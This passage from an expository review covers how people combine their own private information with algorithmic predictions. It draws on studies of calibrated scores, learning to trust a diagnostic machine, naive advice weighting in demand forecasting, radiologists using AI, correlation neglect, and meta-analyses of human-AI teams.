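So when she is doubtful, she should treat the patients with the lower score and not those with the higher one. A doctor who goes by the two confidence values would be unlikely to do this. If she treats all the patients she is doubtful about, 50 of them get a treatment that isn't worthwhile for them, and if she treats none, 50 miss one that is. Her private information has an impact of zero in one group and 40 percentage points in the other, and she can't tell from the score which group is which. A doctor who can also see the patients' recorded features might work it out, but the theorem is about someone who decides from the two values alone.

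Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose to remedy this with a score that fits the user's confidence, a property they call human-alignment. A higher score must mean a higher chance of benefit when the doctor's confidence is the same, and greater confidence must mean a higher chance of benefit when the score is the same. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the score separately for each level of her confidence. In the example, the doctor would first enter whether she is confident or doubtful. If she is doubtful, the screen would show 40 per cent for a patient in the first group and 20 per cent for one in the second. Treating everyone with at least 30 per cent would now be right for all 200 patients.

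But the new score now depends on both X and an answer the doctor gives after seeing the patient, and that answer carries some of her private information. The designer also needs past cases that record both the doctor's confidence and the outcome. More confidence levels require more cases, and still more are needed if doctors rarely use one of the levels.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in existing data from four tasks. People judged which period a painting came from, whether an online comment was sarcastic, which American city a photograph showed, and whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The analysis covered 15,063 judgments by 471 people in the United States, who stated their confidence before and after seeing the algorithm's confidence.

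Whatever people had thought beforehand, a higher score moved them further towards yes, much as the theory assumes. Only in the city task did the score come close to alignment, and only there did people with the algorithm's help do better than the algorithm alone. On paintings, for example, the algorithm scored 86.7 per cent, people scored 72.7 per cent unaided, and they reached 82.0 per cent with its help. (The measure is the chance of ranking a random yes case above a random no case, so guessing scores 50 per cent.)

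The four tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, so they are weak evidence that alignment made the difference. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez themselves advise caution, because they did not compare aligned and misaligned scores on the same task. Participants also judged the same paintings, comments, photographs and personal details as the algorithm, so they probably had less private information than a surgeon has. The theorem doesn't depend on these data, but it shows only that calibrated scores can mislead users in this way, not how often they do.

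### Can users find out by experience?

If the designer can't tell users when to override, they might learn it on the job. The surgeon is well placed to do this because she sees how long every operation takes. Other users see only some of the outcomes, and *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) examines what those users can learn.

De Véricourt and Gurkan model a doctor supervising a machine that recommends for or against a biopsy. She doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is. She finds out whether its recommendation was right, and revises her opinion of it, only if she orders the biopsy. The more highly she thinks of the machine, the more readily she follows it when they disagree.

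An invented example shows how this can mislead her. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease. A better machine flags 90 per cent of the patients who have it and 10 per cent of those who don't, while a worse one flags 60 per cent and 20 per cent. The doctor's machine is in fact the better one, and she is currently following it.

She orders 180 biopsies, of which 90 find the disease and 90 find nothing. Each success multiplies the odds that the machine is better by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each false alarm multiplies them by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. One of each cuts the odds to three-quarters of what they were, so she will wrongly lose faith in the machine long before the 180th biopsy. She has overlooked the evidence from the patients she did not test. A worse machine would have flagged 240 people, not 180.

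Having lost trust in the machine, she goes back to her own judgment. She tests some patients whom the machine cleared, finds that it was often right about them, and starts to trust it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the disease is rare enough, this cycle never ends.

A common disease can lead to the opposite mistake. If 400 of the 1,000 patients have it and the machine is the worse one, following it produces 240 successes and 120 false alarms. The doctor's trust grows, because every two successes and one false alarm together multiply her odds that the machine is the better one by 1.125. The 160 sick patients whom the machine missed never have a biopsy, and she doesn't hear about them. She may end up permanently convinced that the worse machine is the better one.

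One variant of the model comes closer to the question of when to override. In it, the doctor and the machine do better together than either does alone, but the doctor doesn't know how to combine their opinions. She should order a biopsy when either recommends it if the machine flags patients sparingly, but only when both do if it flags them freely. Suppose she starts by requiring both. A machine that flags freely produces more correct flags and more incorrect ones, so every flag she checks strengthens her belief that she has such a machine. She can therefore settle on requiring both opinions when she should have acted on either, and she is certain to if the disease is rare enough.

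ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, contrasts this account with the usual explanation that people override algorithms because they distrust machines. The doctor in the basic model does not distrust the machine. If the model adds distrust by having her give extra weight to the machine's mistakes, she may permanently reject a better machine, but she is also less likely to wrongly accept a worse one.

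These are results about a mathematical model, and real doctors have other evidence, such as when some of the patients a machine missed come back with symptoms. Within the basic model, the doctor learns the truth if she sees the outcome of every case, or if she draws the right conclusions from the cases whose outcomes she doesn't see. A hospital can't order biopsies for everyone, but the designer could help her draw the right conclusions by reporting how many patients the machine flags and how many a good machine should flag.

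### What the designer can still say

The designer of the surgery algorithm could truthfully put statements like these on the screen:

- Predictions for emergency operations are typically out by 40 minutes, and those for planned operations by 15.
- This prediction uses the type of operation and the patient's age and weight. It does not use scans or notes from earlier surgery.
- Last year, surgeons' changes to the predictions for hernia repairs made them more accurate on average. Changes to the predictions for cataract operations made them less accurate.

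The designer needs only X and Y to write the first, which shows surgeons where there is more error to remove, though not whether anyone can remove it. She can also warn users that a case lies outside the range of the data on which she trained the algorithm. She has few or no similar cases to learn from there, so f(X) may be far from the best prediction from X, and she may know this without knowing whether it is too high or too low. *Warnings and Endorsements* reports experiments in which people used an algorithm on data that included such outliers. Warnings and endorsements together brought participants' predictions 49 per cent closer to the optimal ones.

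The second statement requires no data, and a surgeon can compare it with what she knows about the patient. Providing such a list is called feature transparency, and experiments can test whether people make good use of it.

For the third, the designer needs a record of the original predictions, the changes and the outcomes. Even this record is incomplete when people see outcomes only for cases decided one way, as with biopsies. It also shows only how well overrides do on average, and a poor average can hide some very good ones, as it did for the clinician who spotted four broken legs.

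All of this assumes that the algorithm makes the best use of its inputs, and many algorithms do not. When one doesn't, E[v | X] is no longer zero, and the designer can find the error in past cases. She might discover that operations on patients over 80 run 12 minutes longer than predicted. She could tell surgeons to add 12 minutes, but correcting the algorithm would be simpler and more reliable. An instruction makes more sense when she can't change the algorithm, perhaps because the hospital bought it from another company. Likewise, if the rules keep gender out of a criminal risk tool and the tool overstates women's risk as a result, its designer may be able to warn judges.

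The designer can also name circumstances that the algorithm doesn't take into account. "If you know of scar tissue, add 45 minutes" is good advice, and surgeons can apply it even though the designer never learns which patients it concerns. But she can give this advice only if she has thought of scar tissue and has some idea of how much time it adds. She can do that for a few common circumstances, but not for the many rare ones, like the broken leg, or for things that surgeons notice but can't describe.

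For those, the designer can offer only a general rule: users should override the prediction when what they know should change it by more than the usual error in their own estimates. The rule is correct, but to follow it the surgeon has to judge both amounts herself.

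## How do people combine their own knowledge with an algorithm's prediction?

To follow that rule, the surgeon has to treat the patient with scar tissue differently from the other nine. Many people seem to take a simpler approach and move their own estimate about the same fraction of the way towards the algorithm's, whether or not they know something it doesn't take into account. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call this naive advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, and tested for it by asking people to forecast demand for products.

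### A fixed compromise

Suppose a person makes a first estimate, sees the algorithm's prediction, and then gives a final answer. A simple model of the final answer is

final = λ × algorithm's prediction + (1 − λ) × own first estimate

Here λ is the weight on the algorithm. It is 0 for someone who ignores the algorithm and 1 for someone who adopts its prediction. If a store manager first expects to sell 50 units, sees a forecast of 30 and has a λ of 0.4, she ends up at 42. A researcher who has all three numbers can work backwards to the weight:

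λ = (final − first estimate) / (algorithm's prediction − first estimate)

Psychologists have long used this ratio to study advice from other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, call it "weight on advice". The weighting is naive when λ stays the same from case to case, regardless of the person's private information.

A fixed compromise is often reasonable. If you and a stranger both guess the weight of a cow, and you have no reason to think either of you is the better judge, you should move halfway towards the stranger's guess, because your errors will partly cancel. According to Logg and colleagues, people who get advice from one randomly chosen person should generally move halfway towards it, but on average they move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), a theoretical paper, models a person who always gives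 the same weight to their earlier belief. It suggests that such models suit opaque recommendation systems, which users trust only partially because they don't know how the systems produce their recommendations.

Private information makes a fixed weight harder to defend. Let s be the typical error of the user's first estimate, measured from the best prediction, and suppose that this error has nothing to do with v, the impact of private information. The mean squared distance between her final answer and the best prediction is then λ²v² + (1 − λ)²s², which is lowest at

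λ = s² / (s² + v²)

A user with a typical error of 26 units should put a weight of 0.99 on the algorithm when v is 3 units, and 0.11 when v is 75. The best weight is exactly one half when v is as large as her own typical error. That is also the point at which overriding starts to pay for someone who must either adopt the prediction or reject it. (The formula assumes that the user's errors are independent of the algorithm's. Amin and colleagues study people who wrongly assume this of sources that overlap, a mistake called correlation neglect.)

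### Why the best weight can still fail

In the first experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, 359 online participants each predicted demand for 20 products. Two numbers, A and B, described each product, and demand followed the formula

demand = 131 + 1.6A + 0.75B + noise

The algorithm used only A, so A was the public feature and B was the participants' private information. Leaving out B made the algorithm wrong by about 4.5 units for products where B was minor and by about 75 units for products where it was major. One group of participants saw only products where B was minor, another saw only products where it was major, and the third saw a mixture.

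A mixture of minor and major products is the hardest test because no single weight suits every product. Someone who sees only minor products can do well by settling on a high weight, and someone who sees only major ones by settling on a low weight.

Suppose two products both have an A of 50, so the algorithm predicts 131 + 1.6 × 50 = 211 for each. The first has a B of 100, which makes the best prediction 286, and the second has a B of 4, which makes it 214. A participant initially predicts 260 for the first product, which is 26 too low, and 240 for the second, which is 26 too high. The table compares what she could do next, with the size of the remaining error in brackets.

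| Method | B = 100, best answer 286 | B = 4, best answer 214 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the algorithm's prediction | 211 (75) | 211 (3) |
| Keep the first estimate | 260 (26) | 240 (26) |
| Use a weight of 0.4 for both | 240.4 (45.6) | 228.4 (14.4) |
| Use the best weight from 0 to 1 for each | 260 (26) | 214 (0) |
| Add 0.6 × B to the algorithm's prediction | 271 (15) | 213.4 (0.6) |

With a weight of 0.4, she follows the algorithm too much when B is large and too little when B is small. Her average error over the two products is 30 units, worse than the 26 she would have had without the algorithm.

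Varying the weight helps, but only up to a point. For the product with the small B, a weight of about 0.9 takes her to 214. For the other product, the best answer is 286, but every weight between 0 and 1 gives an answer between 211 and 260. She was right to go above the algorithm's prediction but didn't go far enough, so any move back towards it makes her answer worse. To reach 286 she would need a weight of about −0.53, which means moving further from the prediction after seeing it. This is an odd way to use advice, and it makes sense here only because she has reason to think that the prediction is too low and that her own estimate did not fully allow for this.

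The last row of the table shows a different way of using what she knows. She starts with the algorithm's prediction and estimates only how much B should add to it. She assumes that each unit of B adds 0.6 to demand, when it really adds 0.75. Her forecast for the large-B product is still better than any compromise could be, and her forecast for the small-B product is almost perfect.

This method works better because her first estimate combines her reading of A with her allowance for B. The algorithm already accounts for A correctly, so her own reading of A can only add error. A weighted average can't separate the two. With a weight of 0.4 on the algorithm, it keeps 60 per cent of both her allowance for B and her error about A. For the small-B product, her first estimate is 29 units above the algorithm's, and averaging reduces this to 17.4, although B justifies only 3. For the large-B product,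 her first estimate is 49 units above the algorithm's, and averaging reduces this to 29.4, although B justifies 75.

### What the participants did

Balakrishnan and colleagues found, as they had predicted, that participants tended to give the algorithm's prediction a constant weight, so they followed it too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. This raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

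The participants' answers also fell between the two estimates in over 82 per cent of cases, although the best answer lay there in under 55 per cent. So in more than a quarter of cases, participants chose a compromise when the best answer was outside the interval. Better judgment about how far to trust the algorithm would have reduced their errors in these cases, but could not have removed them.

This would have been hard to detect in many studies of advice. Logg and colleagues followed earlier research in changing any weight below 0 to 0 and any weight above 1 to 1, which is a reasonable way to stop a few strange answers from dominating an average. But a participant who first said 260, saw a prediction of 211 and then gave the best possible answer, 286, would be recorded with a weight of 0, as if she had ignored the advice.

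### Why feedback did not cure it

Participants got feedback after each of the 20 products, so they had repeated chances to notice what was going wrong. In the biopsy model, a doctor who sees every outcome eventually learns whether the machine is better than she is, but these participants needed to learn which products the algorithm predicted less accurately than they did.

The two worked cases suggest why this is hard. Suppose there is no noise, and the participant answers 240.4 for the large-B product, then learns that demand was 286. She would have done better to stick with her own estimate, so she trusts the algorithm a little less. She then answers 228.4 for the small-B product and learns that demand was 214. This time she should have moved closer to the algorithm, so she trusts it a little more. If she treats each result as evidence about the algorithm in general, her trust ends up about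 where it started. It will keep falling and rising in the same way over another 18 products of the same kind.

She could draw a better lesson from the same feedback. The algorithm was 75 units too low when B was 100 and 3 units too low when B was 4, which is 0.75 per unit of B both times. To find this, she has to suspect that the algorithm leaves B out and compare its error with B, but she probably notices her own error most. Real feedback also includes noise, which can easily hide a 3-unit effect.

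This explanation is an inference from how the task works, but later experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues fit it. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced their error by 25 per cent, and steering them to depart from its predictions only on the basis of their private information reduced it by 34 per cent.

### How far the result carries

A and B were abstract numbers, which probably made the task harder than many real ones. Before seeing feedback, participants could not know whether B would raise or lower demand, whereas a store manager already knows that a street festival will raise sales.

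Naive advice weighting also can't describe how people handle the clearest exceptions. If a sociologist gives a man in a hip cast no chance of going to the cinema and a formula puts the probability at 0.84, a weight of 0.4 on the formula would produce a combined estimate of 0.34. It is hard to imagine anyone believing that. A constant weight seems much more plausible when the person knows a relevant fact but is unsure how much it matters, such as a road closure two streets away. The experiment included no case like the broken leg, so it can't show when people stop compromising between their own estimate and the algorithm's.

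In other ways the participants' task was easier than a manager's. They had one private feature, it was always a number, and each unit of it had the same effect. After a few products, an attentive participant could have worked out roughly how to use it. A manager's private information might be about a festival one week and a broken freezer the next, and she may never see either often enough to learn its effect from sales figures.

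The participants were also laypeople with no experience of the products. Someone who has ordered stock for 15 years may have learned when her own knowledge matters, or may just have become more confident in her first estimate.

### Do people trust algorithms too little or too much?

Much of the research on algorithm use has asked whether people trust algorithms too little or too much. In the model, that question is about the average size of λ, while naive advice weighting concerns whether λ changes with the case. A person with a constant weight of 0.4 trusts the algorithm too much for the large-B product and too little for the small-B one. If a training course persuades her to use 0.6, her error falls from 14.4 to 8.6 on the small-B product but rises from 45.6 to 55.4 on the large-B one. A course that lowered her weight would have the opposite effects.

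Researchers often cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey as evidence of algorithm aversion, the claim that people generally distrust algorithms. Logg and colleagues point out that the paper's finding was narrower. People became less likely to choose an algorithm over a less accurate human forecaster after they had seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the control conditions, participants chose the algorithm more often than the human.

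Logg and colleagues found the opposite of aversion, which they call algorithm appreciation. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. (Both were true, because the algorithm took an average.) On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people. Similar differences appeared when people predicted the chart positions of songs and how attractive one person would find another. Active researchers who were asked to guess the result of the attraction experiment expected aversion.

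People can show appreciation in this sense and still use an algorithm too little. The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was almost perfect. A person who first guessed 144 and moved 45 per cent of the way towards the advice would end up at about 153, still 11 pounds short. Logg and colleagues stress the difference between distrusting algorithms and overvaluing one's own judgement. Someone who hardly moves towards an algorithm's estimate may move even less towards another person's. The appreciation effect they found shrank when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

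In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) similarly found that people responded too little to the AI's predictions mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information, and less because they underestimated the AI. If that holds more widely, telling users how accurate an algorithm is would address the smaller part of the problem.

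Two large reviews from 2025 find that whether people prefer AI or humans depends on the setting. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 results from 163 studies. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations where they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and favoured humans by 0.50 standard deviations everywhere else. People tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. So although participants in a demand-forecasting experiment misused the algorithm, they probably weren't hostile to it to begin with.

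*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) reviews 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers. It reports an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations, which shrinks towards zero in the most recent years and in more realistic studies. Both reviews compare attitudes and choices across settings, so a designer cannot learn from either average whether people rely on the algorithm in the right cases.

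Experiments from 2026 that estimate weights mostly find that people give substantial weight to both their own judgment and the algorithm's prediction. In a forecasting task, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimates the weight on a personal AI system at 0.55 when it pools all the forecasts. When it calculates a weight for each forecast and averages over participants, the result is 0.41, close to the 0.44 for a human expert. The pooled method counts forecasts more heavily when the person and the AI started far apart, so its higher figure may mean that people moved a larger share of the way towards the AI's forecast when the gap was wide. However, the pooled estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.36 to 0.70.

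If people do behave like this, their weight isn't strictly constant, but it may be changing for the wrong reason. A user can't tell from a wide gap alone whether she has made a big mistake and should move a long way toward the algorithm's prediction, or whether she knows about the festival and should keep her own estimate.

People also differ a good deal in how much weight they give an algorithm. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) studied how people judge the credibility of online information. On average, people gave an AI's assessment about half as much weight as their own impression, but a minority gave the AI more weight than themselves. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants looked at 160 photographs and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. Participants who were 10 points more confident in their own judgment, on a 100-point scale, put about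 0.03 less weight on the AI, and those who thought the AI 10 points more accurate put about 0.03 more. These are differences between people, so they don't show that anyone changed their weight from one photograph to the next when they had reason to.

People who give advice partial weight also take on part of its errors. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment on choosing pension investments where two general-purpose AI models gave materially different advice from the same information. Participants did not fully follow either model, but their choices still reflected a substantial part of the difference. The advice changed how much risk they took but did not detectably improve their risk-adjusted returns.

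*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides striking recent evidence of over-trust. Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems in which the first answer that comes to mind needs checking. Some participants could consult a chatbot as often as they liked, without knowing that it had been programmed to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). The 1,372 participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. (The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* gives 80 per cent for acceptance.) PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that accuracy fell to roughly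 31 per cent with faulty advice, and that access to the chatbot made people more confident even when it was wrong.

Shaw and Nave's participants had no private information, since they could read the same puzzle the chatbot was answering. They also didn't have to answer before consulting it. In the experiments that find weights around 0.4, people usually commit to an estimate first, which gives them something to defend. The order seems to matter even when people do form their own view. In the study of online credibility, an AI assessment had as much influence as 3.5 earlier judgments by other users when people saw it after forming an impression, and as much as 6.1 when they saw it before.

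The advice-weighting model explains little about people who make no first estimate, because they have nothing to average with the algorithm's prediction. A manager who opens the forecast, sees 30 and orders 30 may know that there is a festival on Saturday but not have considered how it affects the order.

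## Do trained experts use their private information well?

A radiologist should find it easier to combine her own knowledge with an algorithm's than the participants in the demand-forecasting experiment did. She has made the same kind of judgment thousands of times and already knows what her private information means. If a chest X-ray shows a cloudy patch and the doctor who ordered it mentions a persistent cough, she doesn't need 20 rounds of feedback to learn that these signs suggest pneumonia. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether such experts do well when they also see an AI's predictions.

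### The radiology experiment

The experiment involved 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They assessed past patients of Stanford's healthcare system. For each patient, they gave the probability of various abnormalities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two abnormalities, cloudy areas in the lungs and problems with the heart or the middle of the chest.

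Agarwal and colleagues showed every radiologist the X-ray, and independently varied whether she also saw the AI's predictions and whether she saw the patient's clinical history (the ordering doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The AI used only the image, so a radiologist who saw the clinical history had private information.

Most participants (159) read 60 patient cases, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case so that they would forget what they had seen. The other 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then read them again with it.

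To score the answers, five chest specialists at Mount Sinai assessed every patient from the X-ray and the clinical history. An abnormality counted as present if the probability they gave it averaged above 50 per cent. This standard is imperfect because a participant who spotted something that all five specialists missed would lose marks, and participants who read the clinical history might agree with the specialists more simply because the specialists had read it too. But many chest conditions have no definitive test to score against, and where one exists, patients usually get it only if a radiologist already suspects something. The main patterns also held when Agarwal and colleagues kept only the cases on which the specialists' verdict was clear.

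On its own, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with a radiologist's estimates was more accurate than 86 per cent of the radiologists, so their estimates added useful information.

Clinical history brought their probabilities 4.0 per cent closer to the specialists' verdicts, a modest improvement that cut the average gap of 0.22 by roughly 0.009.

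On average, the AI's predictions did not significantly help the radiologists, even though seeing a prediction reduced the distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3 per cent. The predictions helped when the AI was nearly certain that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were unsure themselves, but those who were confident that an abnormality was absent did worse with them.

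Some of the harm to confident radiologists may be a statistical artefact. The same person gives slightly different estimates on different days, so a very low estimate tends to be followed by a higher one even without any advice. Sorting cases by the AI's prediction, which is the same each time, avoids this problem and still shows harm when the AI is unsure.

That harm needs explaining, because extra information can't make a perfect reasoner's decisions worse on average. At worst, she can ignore it.

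Misunderstanding the AI is not an obvious explanation. Before starting, participants learned how accurate the AI had been and that it used only the X-ray. They also looked at 50 example cases and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. Afterwards, only 16 per cent said they thought the AI was inaccurate. Nor did participants seem to lack motivation. A bonus for accuracy, randomly offered to some of them, made no significant difference, and they were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same patients' scans.

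So experts can know which inputs an algorithm uses and still combine its predictions badly with their own judgment. Every participant received this information, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

The AI was an older image classifier, CheXpert, and it gave participants only probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to generative AI.

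### Two errors

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with those of a perfect reasoner to find out what went wrong. The comparison uses odds, the chance that an abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A probability of 40 per cent means odds of 2 to 3. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the evidence is among people with the abnormality as among people without it.

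Their model of a radiologist is

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(own odds)

A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and calculates the likelihood ratio given what she already knows. For the radiologists, the best-fitting version of the model gives b = 0.26 and d = 0.87. They underweighted the AI's predictions, so one that should have multiplied the odds by 4 multiplied them by only about 1.4.

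Underweighting the AI's prediction can't explain the harm by itself. A radiologist who makes only this error adjusts her assessment in the right direction but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove that she never does worse with the AI than without it, provided she gives her own information its proper weight.

The second error is correlation neglect. The radiologist's assessment and the AI's prediction are both based on the same X-ray, so the same features often influence both, but the radiologist treats the prediction as independent evidence.

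Suppose that 10 per cent of a group of patients have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. Her odds become 6 to 9, or 40 per cent. The AI has detected the same shadow and nothing else, so it also reports 40 per cent. Its report adds no new information, so she should stay at 40 per cent. If she treats the report as independent evidence, she multiplies by six again and gets odds of 36 to 9, or 80 per cent.

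Underweighting the AI limits the error here. With b = 0.26, the second count multiplies her odds by about 1.6 instead of 6, and she ends up at 52 per cent. A training course that persuaded her to trust the AI fully, but didn't mention the overlap, would raise that to 80 per cent.

Correlation neglect can also move people in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI's prediction is 30 per cent, based on the shadow and a reassuring detail of its shape. The radiologist should lower her estimate from 40 to 30 per cent. But 30 per cent is well above the usual 10 per cent, so on its own it looks like evidence of pneumonia. If she treats it as independent evidence and gives it full weight, she goes up to 72 per cent. The radiologists in the experiment made this kind of mistake. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 per cent, seeing it raised their estimates on average, although a perfect reasoner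 would have lowered hers.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what treating the AI as independent would do:

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in distance from the specialists' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no overshooting | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +0.043 |

Weighted by how often they occur, these gains and losses almost exactly cancel out, which fits the lack of an average benefit.

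Correlation neglect is worth taking seriously because versions of the model without it could not reproduce the harm and fitted the data much worse. But Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis, and they don't claim to know whether radiologists reason badly about overlapping evidence or have a mistaken idea of what the AI picks up. The model also assumes fixed weights, much like naive advice weighting, so it provides little evidence about whether experts adjust their weights to the case better than laypeople do.

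Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors.

### How much of the AI's information is new?

The harm from correlation neglect depends on how much information the person and the AI share. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 per cent of people who have it and 1 per cent of people who don't. If only the doctor's flag is known, the chance of disease is 6.5 per cent. If both flag the patient using independent evidence, it is 83.1 per cent. But if both flags come from the same spot on the same scan, the second adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5 per cent. A doctor who neglects the correlation would estimate the chance at 83.1 per cent.

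Amin and colleagues measure this sharing with information overlap, the fraction of the AI's information that the person already has. In their model, each case offers many small, equally informative clues, and the doctor and the AI each average the clues they have. If the AI uses eight clues and the doctor already has six of them, the overlap is 0.75. Overlap does not measure how much private information the doctor has, because she may have 6 clues that the AI lacks or 600.

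An invented example shows how overlap and the AI's strength together affect error. A doctor has 24 clues, and her general knowledge of such patients is worth another 8. The overlap is 0.75 throughout. The table gives mean squared errors from the model's formulas, scaled so that the doctor's error without the AI is 100.

| Clues the AI uses | AI alone | Doctor with AI, using it perfectly | Doctor with AI, neglecting the correlation |
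|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 200 | 98.1 | 104.0 |
| 24 | 100 | 90.3 | 93.9 |
| 28 | 88.9 | 86.3 | 90.7 |

All three AIs help a doctor who uses them perfectly. If she ignores the overlap between the AI's clues and her own, the weakest AI makes her judgments worse, because she gains two new clues but double-counts six she already had. With the middle AI, she and the AI do better together than either does alone. The strongest AI still improves her judgments, but it would do better without her.

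In general, an AI always helps a doctor who neglects the correlation if the overlap is below one half. With a higher overlap λ, it helps only if

AI's clues > (2λ − 1) × (doctor's clues + clues' worth of general knowledge)

In the example, the AI needs more than 0.5 × 32 = 16 clues. If the doctor had 16 more private clues, the AI would need more than 24. So the more private information a doctor has, the stronger an AI must be for its predictions to help her. If the overlap is very high (above 0.875 for the original doctor), no AI is strong enough to achieve complementarity with her.

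Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap may stay about the same as AI improves. Suppose that an AI can only use clues from a pool of 1,000 recorded ones, and that the doctor knows 750 of them. An early version that uses 100 clues chosen at random from the pool will share about 75 with her, and a later version that uses 600 will share about 450, so the overlap is about 0.75 both times.

This depends on the pool staying the same and the AI drawing from it at random. New sensors or access to more records would change the pool, and doctors may change what they look at. Designers could also reduce the overlap on purpose. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss.

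These results are theoretical, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real settings to future work. The doctor in their model ignores the correlation but otherwise gives the AI as much weight as its accuracy warrants. The radiologists gave it much less weight, so a weak AI would probably do them less harm than the table suggests.

### When advice stops people looking

So far, this section has treated the doctor's private information as fixed. In practice, the AI's prediction can change how much she gathers, because she may see it before deciding whether to ask another question or order another test. In the radiology experiment, seeing the AI's predictions made radiologists take about 4 per cent longer on each reading, so there is no sign that they looked less carefully. But they couldn't examine the patients or order tests.

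In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study a decision-maker who reasons perfectly but must make an effort to gather information. They judge the AI by the quality of her final decisions, without counting that effort.

In the main example, a doctor decides whether to treat each patient. Of every 1,000 patients, 100 are severely ill, and treating one of them scores 3 points. Another 300 are mildly ill, and treating one scores 1 point. Treatment would harm the other 600, and treating one loses 3 points. Leaving a patient untreated scores zero.

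Without AI, the doctor investigates before she decides, though not thoroughly enough to be sure. From the example's figures, we can calculate that she treats about 86 of the severely ill, 133 of the mildly ill and 9 of those whom treatment harms, for a total of 364 points.

Now an AI flags all 100 severely ill patients and nobody else. She treats all 100, which earns 300 points. Treatment would help a third of the remaining patients a little and harm the rest. Telling them apart is no longer worth the effort to her, so she treats none. Her total falls to 300 points, 17.6 per cent less than before.

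The AI made no mistakes, and the doctor responded sensibly given the effort that investigating takes. Her own result, after subtracting that effort, rises from 120 points to 300. Before she had the AI, she investigated largely to find the severe cases, and this also turned up many of the mild ones. Whether investigating less is bad depends on whose burdens count. If investigating means expensive or painful tests, doing less may be worth missing some mild cases. If the doctor is only saving herself the trouble of reading patients' records, the patients would probably not think it worth missing those cases.

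Nobody overrides the AI in this example, and the 133 mildly ill patients look just like the others who go untreated. To catch such losses, Chen and colleagues advise organisations to monitor follow-up tests, reviews of records and checks, as well as final decisions.

They also prove that this problem can't arise when there are only two possible states, such as a bone being broken or not. Advice can then make one state more or less likely, but it can't settle one question and leave another neglected. This result applies to a radiologist checking for a single abnormality, but not to a doctor choosing among several illnesses.

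When there are more possibilities, advice can also redirect people's attention. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a triage worker sorts patients into three serious categories and one routine one. When advice makes the routine category seem more likely, she puts less effort into telling the serious ones apart, and the average value of her decisions falls by about 0.6 per cent.

More informative advice doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Wherever harmful advice is possible, there is a way to add information gradually that makes decisions worse at first and then better. Partial information can lead someone to stop investigating without making up for what she would have found. This result comes from a model, so how often it happens in practice is an empirical question.

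### What many experiments show together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. (Chance may exaggerate this shortfall a little, because picking the higher of two noisy scores tends to pick one that was lucky.)

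The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Two tasks from the same study illustrate this. In identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

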